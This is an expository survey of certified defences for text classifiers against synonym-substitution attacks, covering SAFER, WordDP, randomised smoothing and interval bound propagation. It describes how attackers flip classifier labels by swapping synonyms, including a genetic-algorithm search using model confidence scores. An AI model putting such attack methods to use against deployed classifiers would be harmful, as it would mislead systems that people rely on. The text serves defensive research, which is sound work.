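# Certified robustness to synonym substitution in text classifiers: SAFER, WordDP and the methods that followed

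## Synonym attacks and what a certificate promises

A text classifier gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an e-mail, or a subject for a news article. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They do well on ordinary text, but a small, deliberate change of wording can make them give a wrong answer. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. A word substitution attack changes the text only by replacing words with listed synonyms, which should preserve the meaning.

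One response to such attacks is certified robustness, which aims to prove mathematically, for one input at a time, that no permitted combination of replacements changes the classifier's answer. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) labels many randomly reworded copies of a sentence, returns the most frequent label, and derives its proof from how much the copies of two sentences overlap. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) introduced WordDP, which also averages over reworded copies but derives its bound from differential privacy, a theory developed to protect individual records in databases.

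### A label that flips

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues attacked a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence described a runner in purple striving for the finish line. The second was "A runner wants to head for the finish line", and the model answered with 86% confidence that the first implied the second. Changing "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence switched the answer to "contradiction", with 43% confidence, the highest of the three options.

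Longer texts usually require more swaps. The target model rated one film review negative with 78% confidence. The same attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" three times, "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", and the model then rated the review positive.

The attacker in these experiments could only submit texts to the model and read its confidence scores. It searched with a genetic algorithm, which kept a population of reworded texts, combined those that came closest to getting the wrong label, and tried further swaps on the resulting texts. To check that the swaps preserved the meaning, Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The paper reports no comparable figure for the unaltered reviews, so it is hard to tell whether the other 7.7% reflects ordinary disagreement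 between readers or swaps that changed the meaning.

### The attacker's set

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Take a sentence X with m words x₁, …, x_m. Every word x has a synonym set S_x, which contains its listed synonyms and x itself. The attacker may replace at most R of the m words, each with a member of its own synonym set, and the sentences within reach form the set

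S_X is the set of all texts X′ that differ from the original text X in at most R positions and in which each word x′ᵢ belongs to the synonym set of xᵢ.

The attack succeeds if the classifier gives some X′ in this set a different label from X. Ye and colleagues assume that synonymy is symmetric, so that if "racer" is a synonym of "runner" then "runner" is a synonym of "racer". Wang and colleagues also assume that all the words in a synonym set share that same set, so that if a is a synonym of b and b of c, then a is a synonym of c. The SAFER paper uses L for the length of the sentence (m above), while the WordDP paper uses it for the maximum number of words the attacker may replace (R above). The WordDP paper's set of reachable sentences, its candidate set, depends on that number.

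The obvious way to prove that an attack must fail is to run the classifier on every sentence in S_X. The table shows how long this would take at 1,000 sentences per second for a 20-word sentence with five options per word, including the original.

| Words the attacker may replace (R) | Sentences in S_X | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | under a tenth of a second |
| 3 | 76,081 | 76 seconds |
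| 5 | about 17 million | under 5 hours |
| 10 | about 250 billion | nearly 8 years |
| 20 | 5²⁰, about 95 trillion | about 3,000 years |

Checking every permitted rewording is therefore feasible if an attacker may change only three words of a short sentence, but infeasible if the attacker may change all of them. SAFER mainly addresses the second case, where R equals the length of the sentence. Real texts are also much longer than 20 words. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted the permitted rewordings of film reviews in IMDB, a standard dataset in this research, and found a median of 10³¹ per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

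### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

Most defences for text classifiers are empirical, meaning they have been shown to withstand only the attacks someone tried. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort the field into adversarial training, methods that detect or limit the perturbation, and certification. Most of the work they found is on adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. This can fail badly. When Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of their altered reviews to the training set and trained a new model from scratch, the model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no more robust than before on the test set, because the attack found rewordings it had not learned.

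Image classification has a longer record of such failures. Many attacks on image models follow the gradient, which shows how to change the input slightly so as to raise a wrong label's score the most. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine non-certified defences from that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to hold against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on disrupting the gradient, so standard attacks failed, but adversarial examples still existed and new techniques could find them. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), such breaks have made researchers so sceptical that a new defence must be almost perfect to get published. The paper also argues that attacks face a much laxer standard, and that the "real attack" in many papers is a vague story that does not hold up to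 scrutiny. This criticism is fair, and it applies to synonym swaps too, because an attacker who wants to get a spam message through does not have to keep to a synonym table.

A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives every X′ in S_X the same label as X, including sentences that no attack has tried. The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill, computing power or knowledge of the model, because no sentence in the set changes the label. Jia and colleagues obtained such guarantees for text with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of possible values through a network layer by layer.

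Certificates of this sort are conservative. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a conservative method either certifies that no harmful perturbation exists or returns no certificate, and it may return none even when the input is safe.

The guarantee covers only one input, so an operator has to run the check again for every new review, and a high success rate on a test set proves nothing about new text. It also applies only to one smoothed classifier, the averaging procedure that the next part describes. The network inside that procedure has no guarantee when used alone, and retraining it invalidates existing certificates.

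The last limit is that a certificate covers only the substitutions in its synonym table. It doesn't cover misspellings, inserted sentences, paraphrases or synonyms missing from the table. Ye and colleagues leave these attacks to future work, though they suggest adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set, an approach they call naive. If the table wrongly includes a word that changes the meaning, the certificate guarantees the old label for a sentence that should have a different one.

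### A vote over random variants

SAFER and WordDP both rest on randomised smoothing. It starts from a base classifier f, an ordinary trained model that labels one sentence at a time. Given an input X, the procedure draws random variants Z of X, which in SAFER means replacing each word with a random choice from a perturbation set P_x (a separate list from the attacker's S_x). The base classifier labels each variant. Write g(X, c) for the probability that f gives a random variant of X the label c:

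g(X, c) = P( f(Z) = c ).

The smoothed classifier returns the label c for which g(X, c) is largest. Computing these probabilities exactly is impractical, so the procedure estimates them from the share of votes in a finite sample, which gives the certificate a small, chosen risk of error. *CluCERT* (2025) uses the same kind of vote over random word replacements to certify large language models.

A vote over a sentence's variants is easier to certify than a single answer because the original and attacked sentences can share most of their variants. Suppose that every sentence has 100 equally likely variants, that the two sentences have 90 in common, and that f labels 80 of the original's variants positive and 20 negative. The attacker's swap replaces ten variants. In the worst case, all ten lost variants were positive and all ten new ones are negative, so the vote moves from 80–20 to 70–30 and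 the label stays positive. This argument needs no assumption about f, even if f is a huge network whose mistakes nobody understands, because the 90 shared variants get the same labels whichever sentence they came from.

With only 60 variants in common, the worst-case vote would be 40–60 and the proof would fail. The real vote might still be positive, since the worst case would require f to err on one particular set of 40 sentences, but a method that uses only the vote count cannot rule that case out. SAFER's certificate generalizes this count.

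The defender draws the variants only after the attacker has chosen the sentence, so the attacker cannot pick which variants enter the vote.

### From pixels to words

The technique comes from image classification. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, added random noise inside an image network, averaged its scores over many runs, and proved that small changes to the image could not alter the result. Their system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Cohen and colleagues then simplified the procedure and sharpened the proof. They add Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve of width σ, to every pixel and take the vote. If the leading label has probability at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, the vote cannot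 change for any image within the distance

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

of the original, where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is about 0.64. The formula is also the best possible for someone who knows only the two probabilities: beyond r there is always some base classifier with the same votes whose label changes.

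On ImageNet the method certified a correct label for 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5, roughly enough to move one pixel through half its range. Later in 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the figure to 56%. With more noise, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues became less accurate on unaltered images, labelling 67% correctly with σ = 0.25 but only 44% with σ = 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several negative results suggesting an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

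Gaussian noise suits images because a pixel is still valid when its brightness changes slightly, whereas no word lies halfway between "runner" and "racer". One could add noise to the vectors a classifier uses to represent words, but the result usually corresponds to no word, and a proof about distances between vectors would still have to be translated into one about synonyms. Randomly replacing words with others from a list keeps every variant a sequence of real words.

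It also creates a difficulty that does not arise with images. A bell curve never reaches zero, so the noisy versions of any two images overlap at least a little. Word lists are finite, so two sentences can easily have no variant in common, and then the counting argument gives no guarantee. The designer therefore has to choose lists that make the variants overlap.

### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

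Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and certifies. If a smoothed classifier labels 880 of 1,000 reviews correctly and certifies 810 of those, its clean accuracy is 88% and its certified accuracy is 81%. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels because even a useless classifier that labels every input "positive" has a certificate for every input, since no swap can change its output.

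Certified accuracy is a lower bound: apart from sampling error in the certificates, no attacker who keeps to the table and the limit R can push accuracy below 81%. Attack experiments give an upper bound. If the best known attack flips 30 of the 880 correct answers, accuracy against a perfect attacker is at most 85%. Both bounds depend on the table and on R. A short synonym list makes certification easier, so a comparison of two methods means little unless both use the same table and R.

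### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the output of a randomised computation. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring databases D and D′ (usually databases that differ in one record) and any set O of outcomes, P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ O]. For example, suppose each respondent to a yes-or-no survey question secretly tosses a coin. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A person whose true answer is yes then says yes with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3 for both yes and no answers, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. Since D and D′ can be swapped in the inequality, an outcome with probability p under one database has a probability between p/e^ε and p·e^ε under the other.

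Lecuyer and colleagues noticed that this condition is nearly a definition of robustness. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and Wang and colleagues do the same with a sentence and its words. Neither method concerns the privacy of the training data. Suppose a randomised classifier meets the condition with ε = 0.1, a factor of about 1.105, and gives one label a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. For a neighbouring input, the leading label cannot fall below 0.63 and its rival cannot rise above 0.34, so the predicted label stays the same. With the survey's factor of 3, the bounds would be 0.23 and 0.9, which do not rule out a change of label.

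## How the random sentences are made from synonym tables

Both methods need a table of possible replacements for every word before they can reword a sentence. WordDP draws replacements directly from the attacker's synonym sets, while SAFER builds larger perturbation sets from them.

### Synonyms from word vectors

Ye and colleagues build their table from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors, rather than from a thesaurus. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents one word. A program learns the vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other in a very large body of text, so words that appear in similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

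Similar surroundings do not guarantee similar meaning. "Good" and "bad" both appear before "film", "idea" and "weather", so raw GloVe vectors for the two are close, and a table based on them could let an attacker reverse a review. Ye and colleagues therefore adjust the vectors in two ways. Counter-fitting moves the vectors of known synonyms together and those of known antonyms apart. "All-but-the-top" subtracts the average vector from every word and removes the few directions in which the whole vocabulary varies most, which partly reflect how common a word is. A word x′ then belongs to S_x if

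cos(x, x′) ≥ 0.8,

which means that the angle between the two vectors is at most about 37 degrees.

Counter-fitting is effective at keeping antonyms out of a word's nearest neighbours. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of words from news articles in counter-fitted GloVe and found no antonyms. The neighbours they did find have other problems, which the part on word senses below explains.

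### Chains of synonyms

To build the perturbation set from S_x, SAFER groups words that are connected by a path of synonyms. B_x is the group of all words connected to x. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors for "movie", "picture" and "photo" lie in one plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. "Movie" and "picture" have a cosine similarity of 0.87, as do "picture" and "photo", so both pairs are synonyms. "Movie" and "photo" have a similarity of only 0.5 and are not synonyms, but the path through "picture" puts all three words in one group.

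The perturbation set P_x contains the K words in B_x that are most similar to x, or all of B_x if it has fewer than K words. The default is K = 100, and a larger K makes the smoothed classifier more stable but less accurate. Since every word is most similar to itself, P_x always includes x. A word without synonyms forms a group of one, and SAFER never replaces it.

Groups can grow very large. Jia and colleagues followed chains of neighbours through a vocabulary of 50,000 words and found 19,122 of them in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 79% had no neighbours. SAFER's groups will differ in size from these, because Jia and colleagues' table lists at most eight nearest neighbours per word within a distance limit. But SAFER needs the cap K because unlimited draws from a group like that one could turn "good" into "terrible".

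The cap limits the number of words but sets no minimum similarity. Each link in a chain can span up to 37 degrees, so a word two links away from x can have a similarity as low as 0.28, and a word three links away can have a negative similarity. In a group of 90 words, every member can replace every other, however long the chain between them.

### Drawing a sentence

SAFER gives every member of a word's perturbation set the same chance and chooses for each position independently of the others. The probability of drawing a particular sentence Z = z₁, …, z_m is therefore

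Π_X(Z) = 1 / ( |P_x₁| · |P_x₂| · … · |P_x_m| )

if each zᵢ is in the perturbation set of xᵢ, and zero otherwise. The closest synonym is no more likely than the hundredth. A word with a full set of 100 survives in only one draw in a hundred, so a random version of a review replaces almost every word that belongs to a large group. The draws do not depend on the attacker's limit R.

WordDP's draws do depend on that limit (L in its notation), because Wang and colleagues sample uniformly from the candidate set. WordDP later weights the classifier's answers unequally as part of its certificate. The sampler does not have to list the whole set. If all synonym sets have the same size, it can first choose how many words to change, with probability proportional to the number of candidates with that many changes, and then choose the positions and synonyms.

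Uniform sampling mostly draws sentences with the maximum number of changed words, L, because there are far more ways to change many words than few. For a 20-word sentence with five options per word and L = 3, 96% of the 76,081 candidates differ from the input in exactly three words. With the same options, SAFER would change 16 of the 20 words on average.

The table lists every random sentence that can be made from "The movie was dull", with its probability, using L = 1 for WordDP. In this example, "the" and "was" have no synonyms, "movie" belongs to the group above, and "dull", "boring" and "tedious" are all synonyms of one another. The last column shows which sentences an attacker can write if allowed to change every word.

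| Random sentence | SAFER | WordDP (L = 1) | Within the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was dull | 1/9 | 1/4 | yes (the original) |
| The movie was boring | 1/9 | 1/4 | yes |
| The movie was tedious | 1/9 | 1/4 | yes |
| The picture was dull | 1/9 | 1/4 | yes |
| The picture was boring | 1/9 | 0 | yes |
| The picture was tedious | 1/9 | 0 | yes |
| The photo was dull | 1/9 | 0 | no |
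| The photo was boring | 1/9 | 0 | no |
| The photo was tedious | 1/9 | 0 | no |

A third of the sentences SAFER draws contain "photo", although the attacker cannot replace "movie" with "photo". SAFER deliberately includes words listed as synonyms of "picture" but not of "movie", because without them it could not draw from the same nine sentences when the attacker submits "The picture was dull".

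### What the tables must satisfy

A cosine threshold guarantees the symmetry that both methods assume, because the angle between x and x′ is the same in either order. A list of the eight nearest neighbours may not be symmetric. For example, "picture" might be among the eight words nearest to "daguerreotype" while dozens of words are nearer to "picture" than "daguerreotype" is.

SAFER's proof also requires a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of equal size. The construction ensures this in two steps:

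1. If x′ is a synonym of x, a path of one link connects them. Any word connected to x is then connected to x′ as well, and the reverse also holds, so B_x = B_x′.
2. The size of a perturbation set is K or the size of the group, whichever is smaller. Since x and x′ have the same group, |P_x| = min(K, |B_x|) = min(K, |B_x′|) = |P_x′|.

Perturbation sets within a group are the same size but can have different members. In a group of 5,000 words, for example, the 100 words nearest to "movie" differ slightly from the 100 nearest to "picture". If a group has at most 100 words, all its members share one perturbation set.

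A cosine threshold does not ensure WordDP's stronger assumption, that all the words in a synonym set share that set, as the three words from the example show:

- S_movie = {movie, picture}
- S_picture = {movie, picture, photo}
- S_photo = {picture, photo}

If a table lists "photo" as a synonym of "picture" but not of "movie", an attacker who replaces "movie" with "picture" makes "photo" a candidate for random substitution. A proof that assumes the original and attacked sentences have the same candidate sets does not apply to such a table.

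A thesaurus has the same problem. WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in one sense and "urge" and "advocate" in another. A table that merges the senses puts "commend" and "urge" in the set for "recommend", but "urge" is not a synonym of "commend". Merging each chain of synonyms into a single class risks producing groups like the one Jia and colleagues found, which contained both "good" and "terrible". Cutting the chains would leave some genuine synonyms outside the certificate. Wang and colleagues propose basing the table on GloVe but don't say how to close its sets. The attack they test against, PWWS, takes its synonyms from WordNet.

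### One table for every sense

A table has one entry per spelling, so it offers the same synonyms whatever the word means in a given sentence. In Chiang and Lee's example, a film review reads "I highly recommend it", where "commend" is an acceptable replacement but "urge" is not. They examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news articles and found that only about 20% matched the sense of the original word, while 75% belonged to a different sense.

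Chiang and Lee's count of neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe is more directly relevant to SAFER, which starts from the same kind of vectors. Of the 30 words nearest to a given word, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in the wrong sense and 1.55 were other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". The other 27 or so were none of these. Chiang and Lee classified the words using WordNet, whose synonym groups are narrow, so a reader might accept some of the 27 as synonyms. They consider most of the 27 unrelated to the original word but did not ask human judges.

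SAFER's threshold of 0.8 gives stricter synonym sets than a list of 30 neighbours, but a threshold cannot separate a word's senses. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity distinguishes right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, because those forms tend to be closer to the original than its real synonyms. Raising the threshold would therefore keep a form such as "recommends" and discard a synonym such as "commend".

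Word forms are mostly a grammatical problem, and neither sampler checks grammar. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the example of "like" as a verb, which "similar" cannot replace even though the two are synonyms elsewhere. Several attacks filter out such swaps, for instance by checking the part of speech. A filter is harder to add to SAFER. If it checked the whole reworded sentence, the draws at different positions would no longer be independent. If it checked each replacement against the original sentence, the list for "like" would change from one sentence to the next, and the construction would no longer guarantee the equal-size condition.

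According to *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025), a good replacement has to fit the meaning of the whole sentence, and a synonym may not be enough. By that standard, many of SAFER's random sentences are poor English. The certificate is still valid, because its proof depends only on label counts, but poor substitutions can lower accuracy. If "cool" and "cold" were in one group, "a cool thriller" could become "a cold thriller", and a base classifier that labels the new sentence correctly would vote for the wrong label for the original. Mistakes in S_x are more serious than mistakes in P_x, since S_x defines what the certificate guarantees.

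### How often the meaning survives

Several studies have asked people whether substituted sentences keep their meaning. The worst results come from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), in which judges found that 7% of the altered texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These results are weak evidence about synonym tables, because the attack also deletes words and takes its replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit a gap, and those words can easily be antonyms.

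*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to SAFER's case by testing TextFooler, an attack that chooses among a word's 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Crowd workers saw 100 of its substitutions in context and rated on a seven-point scale whether the meaning was preserved. 24% scored above 5, the level for "somewhat agree". For PWWS, the share was 21% when workers saw the two words alone and 13% in context, which fits the problem with word senses.

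Ratings improve as cosine similarity rises, so a table with a threshold of 0.8 should do better than one with 0.5. Researchers disagree about how strict the threshold should be. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) uses 0.9, chosen after people rated word pairs. Hauser and colleagues object that this excludes many swaps their workers accepted.

Each additional replacement also makes a sentence more likely to contain a bad one. Hauser and colleagues estimated the chance that an attack with i swaps contains only acceptable ones by raising the rate for a single swap to the power i. They concluded that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks contain only acceptable swaps. SAFER replaces far more words than TextFooler. By the same calculation, even if 95% of SAFER's replacements were acceptable, a review with 50 replaced words would have only an 8% chance of containing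 no unacceptable ones.

Swapping in a synonym preserves a text's label much more often than its exact meaning, and a classifier only has to get the label right. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their answer stayed the same for 85% of the original test sentences and for 71% of sentences constructed to be vulnerable to such a swap. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, human labels for original and altered texts agreed in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for pairs of sentences where the task is to judge whether one implies the other. A review usually expresses its sentiment in several places, so one bad replacement seldom reverses it, whereas the relation between two short sentences can depend on a single word.

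All of these studies judged swaps that an attack had selected to fool a model, and Hauser and colleagues note that attacks tend to favour words with low similarity. Random draws avoid that bias, but SAFER draws from up to 100 words per position with no minimum similarity and changes many more words at once. The published rates could therefore be too low or too high for its random sentences. Ye and colleagues describe how they construct the perturbation sets as heuristic and possibly not optimal.

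### What word-by-word sampling leaves out

Both samplers replace one word at a time and keep the number of words fixed, so neither can exchange "put up with" for "tolerate". They may also change part of a fixed expression, turning "kick the bucket" into "kick the pail". Names, new slang and technical terms that have no vector, or no close neighbour, stay the same in every draw. If a classifier relies on such a name, for example an actor's, to recognise good reviews, that name appears in all the random versions and the vote does not reduce its influence.

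*CluCERT* tries to improve its random sentences by filtering them after they are drawn. It takes replacement words mainly from WordNet, supplemented with embedding neighbours and specialist word lists. It then uses a BERT language model to compare each reworded sentence with the original, and discards those below a similarity threshold. It clusters the remaining sentences by meaning and keeps only the largest cluster. It is doubtful that such a filter catches the sentences whose meaning has changed. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common words, a standard sentence-comparison model still gave average similarities of roughly 0.8 or more, close to the thresholds that many attacks use. Replacing words with their antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

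## Training the classifier on reworded sentences

In SAFER and WordDP, the base classifier has to label sentences full of random synonyms. A network trained only on ordinary reviews is likely to make more mistakes on these sentences, so both methods put random replacements into the training data. Calling this step "certified training" is misleading, because it only prepares the base classifier for the noise, and the proof is done later, separately for each input. Methods based on interval bound propagation, by contrast, compute a bound on the worst case during training and adjust the network to improve it.

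### Two training loops

A neural network learns in small steps. In each step, the training program takes a mini-batch, a small group of labelled examples, and computes the loss, a number that grows with the network's mistakes. It then changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. One pass through all the training data is called an epoch.

SAFER keeps this procedure and changes only the sentences:

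```
for each epoch:
    for each mini-batch of labelled sentences (X, y):
        replace every word x of every X with a random member of P_x, giving Z
        compute the loss of f on the pairs (Z, y)
        change the weights of f slightly to lower that loss
```

SAFER trains the classifier on sentences reworded with the same random synonym substitutions it uses at prediction. Ye and colleagues say that a classifier trained in the standard way would also work, but that training on reworded sentences improves the result. They give no accuracy figure for SAFER without this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

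WordDP starts with ordinary text:

```
for several epochs:
    train f on the original pairs (X, y)
for each further epoch:
    for each labelled sentence (X, y):
        draw one sentence X′ other than X from the candidate set of X
        train f on the pair (X′, y)
```

Wang and colleagues use the clean epochs to bring the network to a reasonable accuracy before the noise begins.

Both loops need only one random version of a sentence at a time, whereas a certificate needs many. Over ten epochs, SAFER therefore trains the network on about ten versions of each review, out of far too many to list. The method relies on the network generalising from those ten to the rest.

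Ye and colleagues also apply SAFER to BERT, a large network already trained on a lot of general text. They tune only the top layer, which turns BERT's representation of a sentence into a label. This takes little compute, but the inner layers never adapt to the odd sentences that SAFER produces.

### A vote on either side of the threshold

The certificate is valid for any base classifier, regardless of how it was trained. If the synonym tables allow an attacker to shift at most 15 percentage points of the vote on a positive film review, and there are two possible labels, "positive" needs more than 65% of the vote to be safe. The 15-point limit depends on the words in the review and their synonym lists, so training cannot change it.

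Suppose a network trained on ordinary reviews labels 60% of a review's random versions positive. An attacker could lower this to 45% in the worst case, so the review gets no certificate. After training on reworded sentences, the same network labels 72% of the versions positive. The worst case is now 57%, so the review gets a certificate. Poor training therefore reduces the number of certificates but doesn't make any of them false.

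Lowering the ordinary loss on noisy sentences raises the vote for a simple reason. The usual loss for a pair (Z, y) is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network mislabels Z, another label has at least as high a probability, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. Averaging over the random versions of a review gives

share of wrong votes ≤ average loss / 0.69.

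If the average loss is 0.14, the correct label gets at least about 80% of the vote. Training lowers this average for the training reviews, but lowers it for new reviews only to the extent that the network generalises.

Training cannot recover information that the random replacement has removed. When two words share a perturbation set, a random version of the review doesn't show which of them was in the original, so the classifier has to rely on the rest of the review.

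### Random rewording without the vote

Jia and colleagues tested similar training without smoothing. They added four random rewordings of every IMDB review to the training data and trained a convolutional network (CNN), which slides filters over short runs of words. Under the genetic attack, the network labelled 35.2% of test reviews correctly, compared with 7.9% for a CNN trained only on the originals. Interval bound propagation could certify robustness on 0.3% of test reviews. Because that method gives weak bounds for networks not trained with it, the network's true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Varying the number of rewordings per review from 1 to 64 never produced high robustness.

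To fool an unsmoothed classifier, an attacker needs only one rewording that it misclassifies, among perhaps 10³¹, and training on a handful of random rewordings is unlikely to have corrected that one. SAFER takes a vote over random rewordings, so it can misclassify many of them and still return the right label, as long as they remain a minority.

### Interval bound propagation on one layer

Jia and colleagues trained the classifier directly against the worst case. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues did the same in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), and Ye and colleagues describe the two methods as the first certified defences against word substitution.

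Consider a classifier with one layer that reads a single word, "good", whose synonyms are "fine" and "decent". Each word has a vector of two numbers, invented for this example: good = (2, 1), fine = (1, 2) and decent = (2, 2). The classifier adds the two numbers and subtracts 2.5, and a score above zero means "positive". The method works in three steps:

1. Draw the smallest box around the three vectors. Here both coordinates range from 1 to 2.
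2. Work out the lowest and highest score in the box. They are 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 and 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. For a layer with weights a and constant b, and a box with centre c and half-widths h, the range is a·c + b ± |a|·h.
3. Compute the loss at the worst end of the range. For the correct label "positive", the loss at −0.5 is 0.97. The loss for "good" itself, which scores 0.5, is 0.47.

Training then minimises a mixture of the two losses,

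(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (loss at the worst end of the range),

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst case counts.

The classifier in the example gets no certificate because −0.5 is below zero, even though all three words score above zero. The failure comes from the corner (1, 1), which is inside the box but does not correspond to any word.

Training can shrink the box by moving synonyms closer together. Jia and colleagues make this possible by passing fixed GloVe vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the boxes. If "good" moved to (2, 1.6) and "fine" to (1.8, 2), the lowest score would be 0.9, the word would pass, and the worst-case loss would fall to 0.34. The layer makes a large difference in practice. Using a CNN with the original vectors, or with boxes drawn before the layer, Jia and colleagues could certify at most 52.2% of their development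 reviews.

In a longer text, each position has its own box, and passing the ranges through the network once covers every combination of synonyms. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB test reviews with a CNN trained this way. The genetic attack left 75.0% correct, so the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are close. Computing 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took over three hours. Wang and colleagues wrongly list the method among defences that give no robustness guarantee, since the lower end of the range is the guarantee.

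Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The robust CNN reached only 86% accuracy on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

### Word vectors, depth and BERT

Interval bound propagation computes numeric ranges, so it has to start from word vectors. It also needs each replacement to occupy the same position as the original word. Many modern models split words into pieces, and a synonym may have more pieces than the original, which shifts everything after it. Ye and colleagues consider the method inapplicable to models that read characters or word pieces. Jia and colleagues, however, expect that it could in principle handle misspellings, which would create more alternatives per word.

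Interval bounds can also become looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose one layer computes the same quantity twice, with a value between 1 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1, which later layers can widen further. The problem is worst in long chains of computation, such as those in an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a stored state. Jia and colleagues certified only 63.0% of reviews with an LSTM, compared with 74.2% for the CNN.

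BERT combines these difficulties. It takes word pieces as input, and its common version has 12 layers. Ranges can be computed for its main operation, attention, which weighs the words of a text against each other. Jia and colleagues derived them for the multiplications that attention needs and certified 72.4% of test examples with a small attention model that compares two sentences. But they trained that model with the worst-case loss. Their CNN trained without it had a certified accuracy of 0.1%, so an existing BERT would probably need extensive retraining before the ranges became useful. SAFER avoids these difficulties because it uses only the labels that BERT returns.

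Worst-case training also takes longer. In SAFER's experiments, Ye and colleagues trained the interval models for 60 epochs on IMDB and their own for 10. On Amazon, a collection of product reviews with five possible labels, they used 100 and 20 epochs. Jia and colleagues found that an epoch of worst-case training takes two to four times as long as an ordinary one. If a SAFER epoch takes about as long as an ordinary one, the interval models took roughly 12 to 24 times as long to train on IMDB and 10 to 20 times as long on Amazon. This estimate combines figures from two papers and is not a measured running time. SAFER is slower at prediction, because it has to label thousands of random sentences per input.

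### Bounding the slope: the Growth Bound Matrix

More recent work tries to keep the idea of a worst-case bound while making training faster. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how steeply a network's outputs can change. Their Growth Bound Matrix M has one entry for each pair of an output i and an input coordinate j. The entry is at least as large as the partial derivative of output Fᵢ with respect to that coordinate, ignoring its sign, at every permitted input. If a substitution moves the coordinates by δ, then

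|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

In the one-layer example, both entries of M are 1. Replacing "good" with "fine" moves each coordinate by 1, so the bound on the change in score is 2, although the score does not change. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the ordinary loss, with a weight that balances the two.

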